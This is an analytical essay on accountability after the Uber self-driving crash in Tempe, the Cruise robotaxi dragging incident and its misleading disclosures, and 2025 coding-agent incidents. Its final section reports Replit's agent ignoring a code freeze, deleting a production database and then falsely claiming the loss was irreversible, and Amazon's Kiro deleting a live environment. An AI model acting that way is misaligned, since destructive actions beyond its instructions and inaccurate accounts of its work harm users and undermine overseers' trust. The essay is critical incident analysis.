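Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own experimental driving system, which used radar, cameras and lidar (a laser scanner). The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then calculated the object's likely path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

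This method failed in Herzberg's case because of two design choices. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions and started again. It also did not include crossing the road among the possible goals of pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone steadily as a pedestrian, and it never classed Herzberg as one.

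| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
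| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. For the next second it suppressed braking, as Uber had designed it to do. This "action suppression" applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the operator got no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to make it less severe. It therefore sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gentle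 slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the pause alone would probably have changed little, because at the permitted rate of build-up the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and it had only 1.2. The four seconds before that mattered more, when the software was detecting her but repeatedly discarding her tracking history. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software that kept an object's history and allowed for jaywalking. The simulated car recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time, though Uber was testing its own fix.

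The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that warned of collisions and braked automatically. Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving the car, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had a commercial interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing body, got a similar result on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority, and left the factory brakes on.

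### What Vasquez was doing

Uber's procedures made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency. Operators had to watch the road and the system, with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Video shows that for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone before setting off. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down for the last time about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

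Records that Tempe police obtained show that her account streamed a television show from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59, a minute after the crash. She told the Board that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. According to Fox News (2023), her lawyers later claimed in court that she was looking at a messaging app used by Uber employees while the show was playing.

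The camera did not show the phone's screen, so the streaming records do not prove that she was watching the show at that moment. If she was reading a work message, and Uber expected operators to read messages while driving, the company would share some of the responsibility. Looking away would still have been unsafe, and Uber's written policy banned handheld phones in a test car. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, part of the evidence for the main report, describes posters with the same rule beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe.

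The Board concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it short of Herzberg. In the self-published critique *Death By Uber 4*, Green replies that some normal drivers would still have hit her, because she appeared in an unlikely place and walked into the car's path. The police visibility test is weak evidence on this point, because the officer who saw a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away was driving at 5 mph in a test set up for that purpose.

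### Automation complacency and the empty seat

Researchers call the drift of attention in people who monitor machines "automation complacency". The NTSB cites evidence of it from industrial simulations, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer, so improving a machine can make its human backup less effective. Vasquez had completed the same 11-mile route 73 times in autonomous mode.

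Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the logging, and gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The Board found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and occasionally required her to look away from the road. It also left her without a colleague who could help watch the road and remind her of her duties. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, accused Uber's managers of automation complacency too, because they had removed the second person when the tests were going well.

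Uber could have discovered how its operators behaved, because every car had a camera facing the driver. But supervisors rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy called for dismissal. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had earned a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017.

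The unit that ran the tests employed more than 1,000 people. It had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in that field.

### What the Board concluded and recommended

The Board named as the probable cause Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It then listed contributing factors, in this order:

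1. Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
2. Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators
3. Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency
4. Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
5. The Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing

The Board attributed the first three to an inadequate safety culture at Uber. This summary omits the move to one operator, the suppressed braking and the disabled Volvo system, although the Board criticised each in its detailed findings. A journalist who quoted only the summary would have told readers about the operator's phone and the poor safety culture, but not about how the software lost Herzberg's path.

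The fourth factor also involves design. Herzberg's blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, and signs told pedestrians not to cross there. But a decorative brick pattern on the median looked like a path leading to the road. The city replaced it with rocks after the crash.

Arizona required almost nothing of companies that tested with a person in the car. Investigators were told that state bodies had collected no safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

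The Board made six recommendations to four bodies:

- It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to make companies submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments continuously.
- It asked Arizona to require an application that explains how the company will manage crash risks and inattentive operators, and to have experts judge it before granting a permit.
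- It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to tell other states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same two rules.
- It asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, a formal method for finding and controlling risks across the company.

The NTSB (2019) sent these recommendations to NHTSA on 11 December and asked for a response within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) replied on 6 March, within the deadline, but the Board has no power to make a regulator comply. Twenty months after the crash, other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. Uber expected to finish its safety management system by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

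The clearest changes came before the Board recommended anything. Uber stopped road tests the day after the crash and commissioned an outside review. It resumed them nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Pennsylvania officials told investigators that the crash had strongly influenced their July 2018 guidance, which asks for a second operator or enhanced training above 25 mph. So the crash and the Board's conversations with Uber during the inquiry may have led to more changes than the published recommendations did.

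### The company as a party to the inquiry

The Board can subpoena evidence and publish its conclusions, but it cannot fine, prosecute or regulate anyone. Under its own rules it does not determine rights or liabilities, and a federal statute bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. It relies on a party system, in which organisations with relevant knowledge help establish the facts, but the Board alone decides the probable cause. In Tempe the parties were Uber's testing unit, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation.

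This arrangement gave investigators access to expertise they could hardly have found elsewhere. Uber supplied a full set of data from the trip and a playback of what the sensors had detected. Investigators also told the company about safety problems as they found them, so it could start fixing them early.

Critics of the party system object that it lets an organisation under scrutiny help assemble the evidence about itself. According to the Tempe docket, for example, the group that examined Uber's operations and safety culture had two members, a Board investigator and Uber's own head of system safety. Uber and the Arizona department both helped with the inquiry, though the Board ultimately criticised them. Neither Vasquez nor Herzberg's family was a party to it.

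The severity of the findings suggests that Uber did not control the result. Investigators checked the company's driving data against Volvo's recorders and used phone records that police had obtained from outside companies. They had less opportunity to check motives, and the reasons given for suppressing braking and removing the second operator are largely Uber's own statements. A log can show that a car waited one second, but investigators would need internal messages or candid witnesses to learn whether anyone had objected to the delay. Green reports that an Uber engineer had expressed concern a few days before the crash.

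### The prosecution

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further reasons. Her letter also recommended that police investigate Vasquez further (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*).

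In September 2020 Vasquez pleaded not guilty to a grand jury's charge of negligent homicide, according to an update to Smart Cities Dive (2019). The charge carried at least a year in prison, according to the television station KTNV. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. The court could reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

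Prosecutors maintained that Vasquez was ultimately responsible because her job was to watch the road and take over when necessary. They got the sentence they wanted, while the defence had asked for six months, according to GadgetBlog's *Uber safety driver involved in fatal self-driving car crash pleads guilty*, a repost of a news report. The defence said she had been looking at a work app. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in an Arizona law journal, raises a wider argument in her favour, that it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly when an automated car fails to warn them. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed these arguments.

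The two outcomes differ in large part because the institutions had to answer different questions. The Board asked what had made the crash possible and what would make another less likely, so it could examine software, staffing and state rules without finding anyone guilty. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed an offence, which for negligent homicide in Arizona means showing a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. The video and phone records were evidence of this against Vasquez. The decisions at Uber were spread across engineers and managers, and each had a stated reason, such as avoiding false alarms or radar interference. This may explain why Polk's office did not charge the company, but the office gave no reasons, so nobody outside it can check.

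Polk cleared Uber eight months before the Board published its findings. Prosecutors charged Vasquez ten months after publication. By then they had a federal report that criticised Uber in detail, but they did not go on to charge the company.

Despite the phrase "system finding", the Board, like the prosecutors, put Vasquez first among the causes. Green finds this astonishing in a report that explains at length why people are bad at the job she had. He suspects that safety agencies reserve "probable cause" for the last event before an accident and call earlier decisions "contributing factors". That would explain why Uber came second even though it had months to prevent the crash and Vasquez had seconds. Green would ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the harm. This is a better guide to prevention, although he also uses it to argue that Herzberg was probably the major cause of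 her own death. But Uber was testing on city streets and had trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, so it had to plan for people who made her mistake.

### Whether Vasquez was a scapegoat

Vasquez had the authority to prevent the crash, since touching the brake or the wheel would have given her control. She also had access to the information she needed. Street lights lit the road, nothing blocked her view, and she told investigators that operators routinely met jaywalkers. The Board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. The first part of the working test therefore counts against her, but only for her own task, because she had no control over how the software tracked pedestrians, when it braked or whether anyone sat beside her.

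The substitution test gives a less clear answer. Almost any competent person's attention would have wandered after 73 uneventful circuits. Playing a television show is more deliberate, and Vasquez began streaming before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip cannot explain it, though earlier trips might explain why it seemed safe. Uber caught 18 operators using phones, so her behavior was not unusual enough to surprise the company, and because it checked so rarely, the true number may have been much higher. The test does not clear Vasquez, but it does show a workforce problem that Uber knew about and had not solved.

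The Board examined Uber, Arizona and federal regulators as well as Vasquez, so its report did not make her a scapegoat, even if its first sentence on cause gave her too much prominence. Prosecutors, by contrast, had already cleared Uber, without explaining why, when they turned to her. Some penalty for Vasquez was defensible, because she broke a rule that existed to protect people like Herzberg. But she alone carried the criminal blame for a crash that also depended on decisions she could not influence, which makes her at least partly a moral crumple zone. Without the Board's report, the official record would consist largely of her guilty plea and the letter clearing Uber.

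## The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. Nobody was in the car, so there was no driver to charge, as there had been in Tempe. Most of the blame concerned what Cruise's executives, lawyers and press officers told the authorities afterwards. The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and published together with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

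### Why the car pulled over

At about 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman stepped into the crosswalk ahead against the pedestrian signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

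Exponent found that the car moved a second time because its software misjudged the collision. The software was designed to stop the car immediately after a frontal impact with a pedestrian and to pull over after a side impact. It distinguished the two by the object's tracked position just before contact. By then the woman was lying so close to the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg. The software located her at the side of the car, which began pulling over. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and should have had no reason to move, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. It stopped after 20 feet because her body was holding back a wheel, and the software treated the uneven wheel speeds as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have driven on for up to 100 feet.

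Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault. As at the Moerdijk chemical plant, the harm came from a controller acting on an incorrect assessment of the situation. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and stopped to investigate.

It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it had to start braking 0.78 seconds before contact, the moment she landed in its lane. It sent the brake command 0.25 seconds before contact. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) stresses that it was therefore physically possible for the car to miss her. That would have required an instant reaction, so this is a weak criticism if it concerns only the last second. His point about the preceding seconds is stronger. The robotaxi had sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, although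 California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. It had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other.

### What officials and reporters learned

Some of Cruise's contractors had evidence of the dragging almost at once. According to notes from an internal review, one remote operator in Arizona saw the pedestrian on the car's hood and heard bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. Nobody told the executives that night. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from technical data that the car had probably moved with her underneath, and told an internal channel of 77 people. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging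 was discussed.

By then Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with the press. Early reports had blamed the robotaxi alone, partly because the fire department's statement did not mention the Nissan. Cruise responded by showing journalists a video that ended at the moment of impact and telling them the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting her. On the first night, its press officers did not know this was false. At 6:45 a.m. the senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to change the public statement. The press team kept repeating the false claim into the afternoon, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. When a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging on 5 October, Cruise chose not to reply.

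Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video that included the dragging, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Wood played it from home over a poor internet connection. The most important agencies were the federal regulator, NHTSA; the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars; and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides.

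| Contact on 3 October | What happened with the video | When officials learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, morning | Played twice, with connection problems | An adviser noticed the car move again but did not ask about dragging |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Kept cutting out; two people recalled that Wood paused it at the impact and never resumed | After Cruise sent the file at 1:40 p.m. |
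| DMV and highway patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Several Cruise staff recalled the full video, with glitches; officials recalled one that ended at the first stop | Later, from another agency |
| CPUC, by telephone, about 12:30 p.m. | Cruise's employee said he offered to show it; the CPUC's analyst swore that he did not | Cruise sent the file on 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | Played without trouble, as many as six times | At the meeting, because they asked |

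Cruise did not raise the dragging itself in any of these conversations, though it had expected to discuss it with NHTSA. Notes from the preparatory meeting record a deputy general counsel's view that the car's movement was the "biggest issue candidly", and the team had drafted an answer.

NHTSA requires written reports to describe events before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first report, filed that afternoon, also left out the dragging, and in its ten-day report Cruise stated that there was nothing to update. The paralegal who prepared both said he did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first, and nobody reviewed the second. Cruise included the dragging only in its third report, on 3 November, after GM pressed it to do so.

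### The findings on leadership and intent

Quinn Emanuel began work on 25 October, the day after the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Its report, dated 24 January 2024, blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. No one had taken charge of disclosure. Different employees attended different meetings, some without having seen the full video. The chief executive and chief operating officer disbanded the crisis team within a day.

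Quinn Emanuel wrote that the duty to disclose lay with senior lawyers and government affairs staff, who had left a technical expert to play a video and a paralegal to file legal reports. It rejected two easier explanations, the engineer's bad connection and the paralegal's omission. It criticized the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, just as strongly. After the suspension, Vogt had complained to colleagues that the government affairs team had not volunteered the information, and said he remembered "inconsistent reports" of what the team had shared. The firm took this as further evidence that Cruise needed new leaders.

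The report was more cautious about intent, concluding that the evidence so far "does not establish" that anyone set out to mislead regulators. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours and had shown it to city officials, who were likely to talk to the DMV, so a plan to hide it from the DMV made little sense.

This is a good argument against a plan to suppress the video, but it does not explain Cruise's silence afterwards. Straight after the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer who had attended wrote that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. He and others received the draft of the first written report that day, and no one discussed adding the dragging. One interviewee recalled a colleague saying after the DMV meeting that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". Quinn Emanuel reasoned, correctly, that relief does not prove an earlier intention to deceive. But anyone who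 felt relieved knew that the regulator had missed something, and could have told the regulator that afternoon.

The firm also judged Cruise's statements to the press more leniently than its evidence warranted. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) argues that Cruise misled the public and that this became intentional at some point. Cruise kept using a statement that senior staff knew to be false, which supports his argument.

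In November 2024, to settle a federal criminal case, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, which went further than its lawyers had. The company made this admission as part of a bargain, so it does not show what any particular employee intended. But it suggests that the phrase "does not establish" described the evidence in January 2024 and was a poor basis for saying that Cruise had been cleared.

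### The price Cruise paid

| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits; within days Cruise stops driverless service everywhere |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls the software on 950 vehicles |
| 19 November 2023 | Vogt resigns |
| 14 December 2023 | Cruise cuts 24 per cent of its workforce, as much of its senior leadership leaves |
| June 2024 | The CPUC approves a penalty of $112,500 |
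| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA announces a civil penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports |
| 14 November 2024 | Cruise agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine and a deferred prosecution, in which prosecutors drop the charge if the company meets their conditions |
| 10 December 2024 | GM stops funding the robotaxi business |

The recall covered the fault that had caused the dragging. According to NHTSA, Cruise said the system could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. Cruise had developed an update that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

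The three penalties came to about $2.1 million. Fortune (2024) had reported in January that Cruise could be fined $1.5 million in California alone and had offered to pay $75,000. GM had spent billions on Cruise, so the penalties mattered far less than the suspension, which stopped the business in its home city. GM attributed its exit to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition, so the crash was probably only part of the reason.

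### Legal privilege and the law firm's report

Companies often give this kind of review to a law firm because legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client from disclosure to courts and opponents. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court applied the privilege to what employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal inquiry. The privilege does not cover the facts themselves, so a regulator can still demand the car's logs or ask an engineer what he saw.

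Privilege can make a company more willing to let investigators read everything, since the company keeps control of what they write. It protects the people they interview much less, because the privilege belongs to the company, which can give an employee's statements to prosecutors without her consent. A dispatcher or engineer who speaks frankly to the firm's lawyers therefore relies on her employer's future goodwill.

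Cruise waived privilege over the report and over its in-house lawyers' communications between 2 October and 3 November 2023 about the crash. It kept privilege over communications with outside law firms, including Quinn Emanuel, and with consultants and GM. Outsiders can read the passages that Quinn Emanuel chose to quote, but Cruise did not release the firm's advice or drafts. The firm also briefed the boards orally during the review, which left fewer written records to disclose.

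On 12 January a CPUC judge ordered Cruise to file the report by the end of the month and to produce a witness who could answer questions about it. Cruise released the report a few days early, with a covering letter saying that its board had decided to publish "in full transparency". The company deserves some credit for the early release and for waiving privilege over its lawyers' messages, but it could not have kept the report private for long.

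### What made the report credible, and what it left out

The strongest reason to trust the report is its detail. It quotes embarrassing messages with times and often names, and it includes evidence against its own conclusion on intent, so readers can disagree with it, as Smith does. Regulators also had their own recollections and records, so they could easily have exposed a whitewash.

The Quinn Emanuel report was damaging to Cruise's leaders, but the firm worked for Cruise and GM and reported to their boards. Most of the executives it criticised had left by the time it was published. The report found that former managers had led badly, but it did not find proof that anyone meant to deceive. That suited Cruise, which wanted its permits back and faced investigations by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The finding may still be right, but given these interests,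 readers should give more weight to the quoted messages than to the firm's summary of them.

Smith points out that the report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. It mentions that GM urged Cruise to disclose the dragging, which reflects well on GM, but gives no names or quotations. According to Fortune (2024), GM had taken "more of a back seat approach" before the crash, and its chief executive later called the affair "uncharacteristic". Whether GM should have supervised Cruise more closely is an obvious question for an accountability review, and GM, which was also a client of the law firm that wrote the report, had an interest in the answer.

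Quinn Emanuel's review did not cover safety, which the firm left to engineers. Exponent excluded Cruise's wider safety systems and culture and relied on data that Cruise supplied, and its published report has many passages blacked out. Koopman had to combine details from the two reports to work out that the car moved again before its remote staff had any chance to intervene. He argues that the car should have needed their approval to move. Most of Quinn Emanuel's recommendations concern how Cruise should talk to regulators, and a company could adopt all of them without becoming any less likely to have a crash. When Cruise announced the report, it said that its car had "unavoidably" struck the woman, but Exponent had written only that the collision "may not have been avoidable".

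The inquiry also lost witnesses because of the job cuts. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two remote operators only after the December layoffs, and then one declined an interview and the other did not reply. It also could not interview four other contractors who had been at the scene, some of whom refused after losing their jobs. The firm did not consider the missing interviews essential, but these people were among the best placed to say how early Cruise could have known.

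### Whether the departures were fair

Eleven people who were directly or indirectly involved in the briefings left Cruise. The case against the most senior of them is strong. Vogt had taken control of what the press would see, took part in the discussion about whether to correct the public statement, and had the authority to order a correction or a call to the DMV. He and his colleagues also had the information and time needed for either.

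The substitution test is harder to apply because the result depends on who the substitute is. The software engineer Dan Luu, who published a condensed version of the report, thinks the conduct it condemns is normal in technology companies, and probably more open than at most large ones. If so, another technology executive might well have done the same. But Cruise ran cars on public streets under safety permits, so the fair comparison is with a competent manager in aviation or medicine. Luu's observation is more useful as a finding about the system. Cruise had brought the habits of an unregulated industry into a regulated one, and replacing its leaders would help only if their successors had different habits.

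For the top executives, then, removal was mostly accountability. For the rest of the eleven it is impossible to tell, because the report does not list them or describe their roles, and "indirectly" involved could include someone with no say in the decision. The people who left had handled the disclosure badly. Their departure did not establish who was responsible for the car's design, or why Cruise had put into service a car that could lose track of a person it had just hit.

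## Coding agents that deleted data or caused outages

Cruise hired a law firm to review what it had told regulators, but software companies mostly review their own failures, using the blameless postmortem. Some of those failures now involve coding agents, AI agents that write and run software and sometimes change systems that customers are using. Replit, which sells a coding agent, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, each had such an incident in 2025. Neither company appears to have published a full postmortem, so the public accounts come from a customer, anonymous employees and company statements.

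### How software firms write a postmortem

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's handbook on keeping large online services running, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the repair, the causes and the follow-up work. Google advises teams to decide in advance which events require one. Its common triggers are:

- an outage or slowdown that users notice, beyond a set threshold
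- any loss of data
- an on-call engineer having to intervene, for example to undo a release
- a repair that takes longer than a set time
- a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person had to discover the problem

Anyone with a stake in the event can also request a postmortem. The writer fills in a standard template with fields for the date, authors, status, summary, impact and root causes. Medrano Llama (2022) illustrates the template with Google's invented example of a Shakespeare search service that fails for 66 minutes after scholars discover a new sonnet. Senior engineers then review the draft to check whether the team saved the key data, whether the analysis of causes goes deep enough and whether the planned repairs have the right priority. Finally, the team shares the document widely and stores it where others can find it.

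The main rule of wording in a post-incident review is to accuse no person or team. The writer assumes people acted in good faith and asks why their information was wrong or incomplete. This is difficult because the timeline still shows whose action set off the outage. Google tries to reward candour. One engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes received two small bonuses, and applause from thousands of colleagues, for undoing the release quickly.

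John Allspaw, an engineering executive at the online marketplace Etsy, argued for this approach in a 2012 essay that he later reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap (2013). Like Dekker, he warned that fear of punishment keeps people silent, so managers know less about how the work is done. At Etsy, engineers involved in an incident described what they did, its effects, and what they had expected and assumed, according to *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*. Allspaw's essay gave no practical instructions, so Etsy (2016) later released a guide for people who lead these discussions.

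Google's description of the method is weaker on tracking repairs. Repairs become prioritized tasks, like other bug fixes, but Google's chapter has much more advice on writing and sharing a postmortem than on checking that the repairs worked. The status of the postmortem in the Shakespeare example is "Complete, action items in progress", so a team can finish its postmortem while the fault is still there.

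Reviewers can also assume that an agent acted in good faith, because asking what information it had and what it could do with that information leads to causes that someone can fix. With people, the reason is that they may withhold evidence if they fear dismissal, which an agent will not do.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was "vibe coding" an app with Replit's agent. He described the software in ordinary language and the agent wrote it. On the ninth day the agent deleted the app's production database, which held real data. According to SaaStr, the losses included 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

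Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. But The Register quotes Lemkin's remark about the warnings directly after his complaint that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people, so it is unclear what the warnings were about.

The freeze existed only as text in that conversation, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it. The agent had direct access to the production database while developing the app. Lemkin had not known this. In its account, SaaStr wrote "Our fault?" and explained that the team never imagined the test version and the live app would share one database.

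On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem (California Insider, *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*). He did not blame Lemkin for using real data or misunderstanding the product. He announced automatic separation of the development and production databases, better tools for restoring earlier versions, and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any (Fortune, 2025).

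The separation of development and production databases was a trial feature at first, and Replit expected it to reach every user within weeks with no action on their part, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Replit's current documentation describes a separate production database for each published app. On newer infrastructure, Replit creates it automatically if the development database contains data. Users with an older type of database still have to switch it on themselves when they publish. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode is a real code freeze, because the agent can still make changes at other times.

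### Why the agent's apology was not a finding

The agent first told Lemkin that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since he last logged in. When he asked whether it had deleted the whole database without permission, it said it had, largely repeating the wording of his question as reported by PC Gamer. It then told him that the deletion was irreversible. Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* quotes a fuller confession, including the line "I panicked instead of thinking."

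These statements attracted a lot of attention, but some are much better evidence than others. Database logs could confirm that the agent ran the deletion command, and a record of its queries could show whether they had come back empty beforehand, but no log could confirm that it panicked. The agent gave that explanation in reply to an angry customer, and people often answer such messages by apologizing for panicking. Even if something inside the model did resemble panic, calling it that would not help an engineer decide what to change.

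The claim that the data was lost for good was false. Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which already stated that restoring an earlier version also reversed database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying to conceal what it had done. TechTarget reports Masad's simpler explanation that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". His explanation is more useful because Replit could test it by giving the agent the documents and asking the same question again. It is still the company's own account, and Replit does not seem to have published such a test.

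An agent's unchecked statements can also distort other people's accounts. SaaStr's analysis repeats that the agent "panicked" after seeing empty queries, as if this were an established cause. California Insider wrote that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, shortly before reporting that Replit had backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data he could recover in minutes.

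An agent's explanation can still give investigators a lead. If they have saved the conversation, they can rerun the agent from the same point and see whether a neutral question produces the same explanation. They shouldn't treat remorse as a corrective action, since an apology doesn't change the agent's permissions. According to The Register, Lemkin later complained that the agent had broken the freeze again.

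### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS system had been interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The system was Cost Explorer, which customers use to examine their cloud spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran. Employees also said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which was normally required.

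Amazon answered that this was "user error, not AI error". It told the newspaper that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It called the involvement of AI a coincidence, saying that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. In a public rebuttal, Amazon stressed that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems and, according to the Financial Times, staff training.

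Amazon and the newspaper also disagreed about a second outage, which the newspaper's sources linked to an older Amazon coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had occurred, but in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

Amazon wrote an internal postmortem of the December event, according to the Financial Times, but outsiders have not seen it. Kiro was able to delete the environment because the engineer had broad permissions, but this does not explain why its request for authorisation failed to prevent the deletion. The engineer may have approved the deletion, in which case a reviewer would want to know what the request had displayed. Or someone may have configured Kiro not to ask, in which case the reviewer would want to know whether Amazon allowed that on production systems.

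### Which description would prevent a repeat

In both incidents, people could truthfully blame the user, the agent or the permissions. The descriptions are compatible, but they suggest different repairs.

| Description | Replit | AWS | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user erred | Lemkin did not check whether the test and live versions shared a database | An engineer let Kiro work through a role with too much access | Train or warn users |
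| The agent erred | It ran a destructive command during a freeze | It chose to delete an environment in use | Improve the model or its instructions |
| Permissions allowed it | The agent could delete live data while developing the app | The role allowed deletion without a second approval | Separate databases, narrower roles, required approval |

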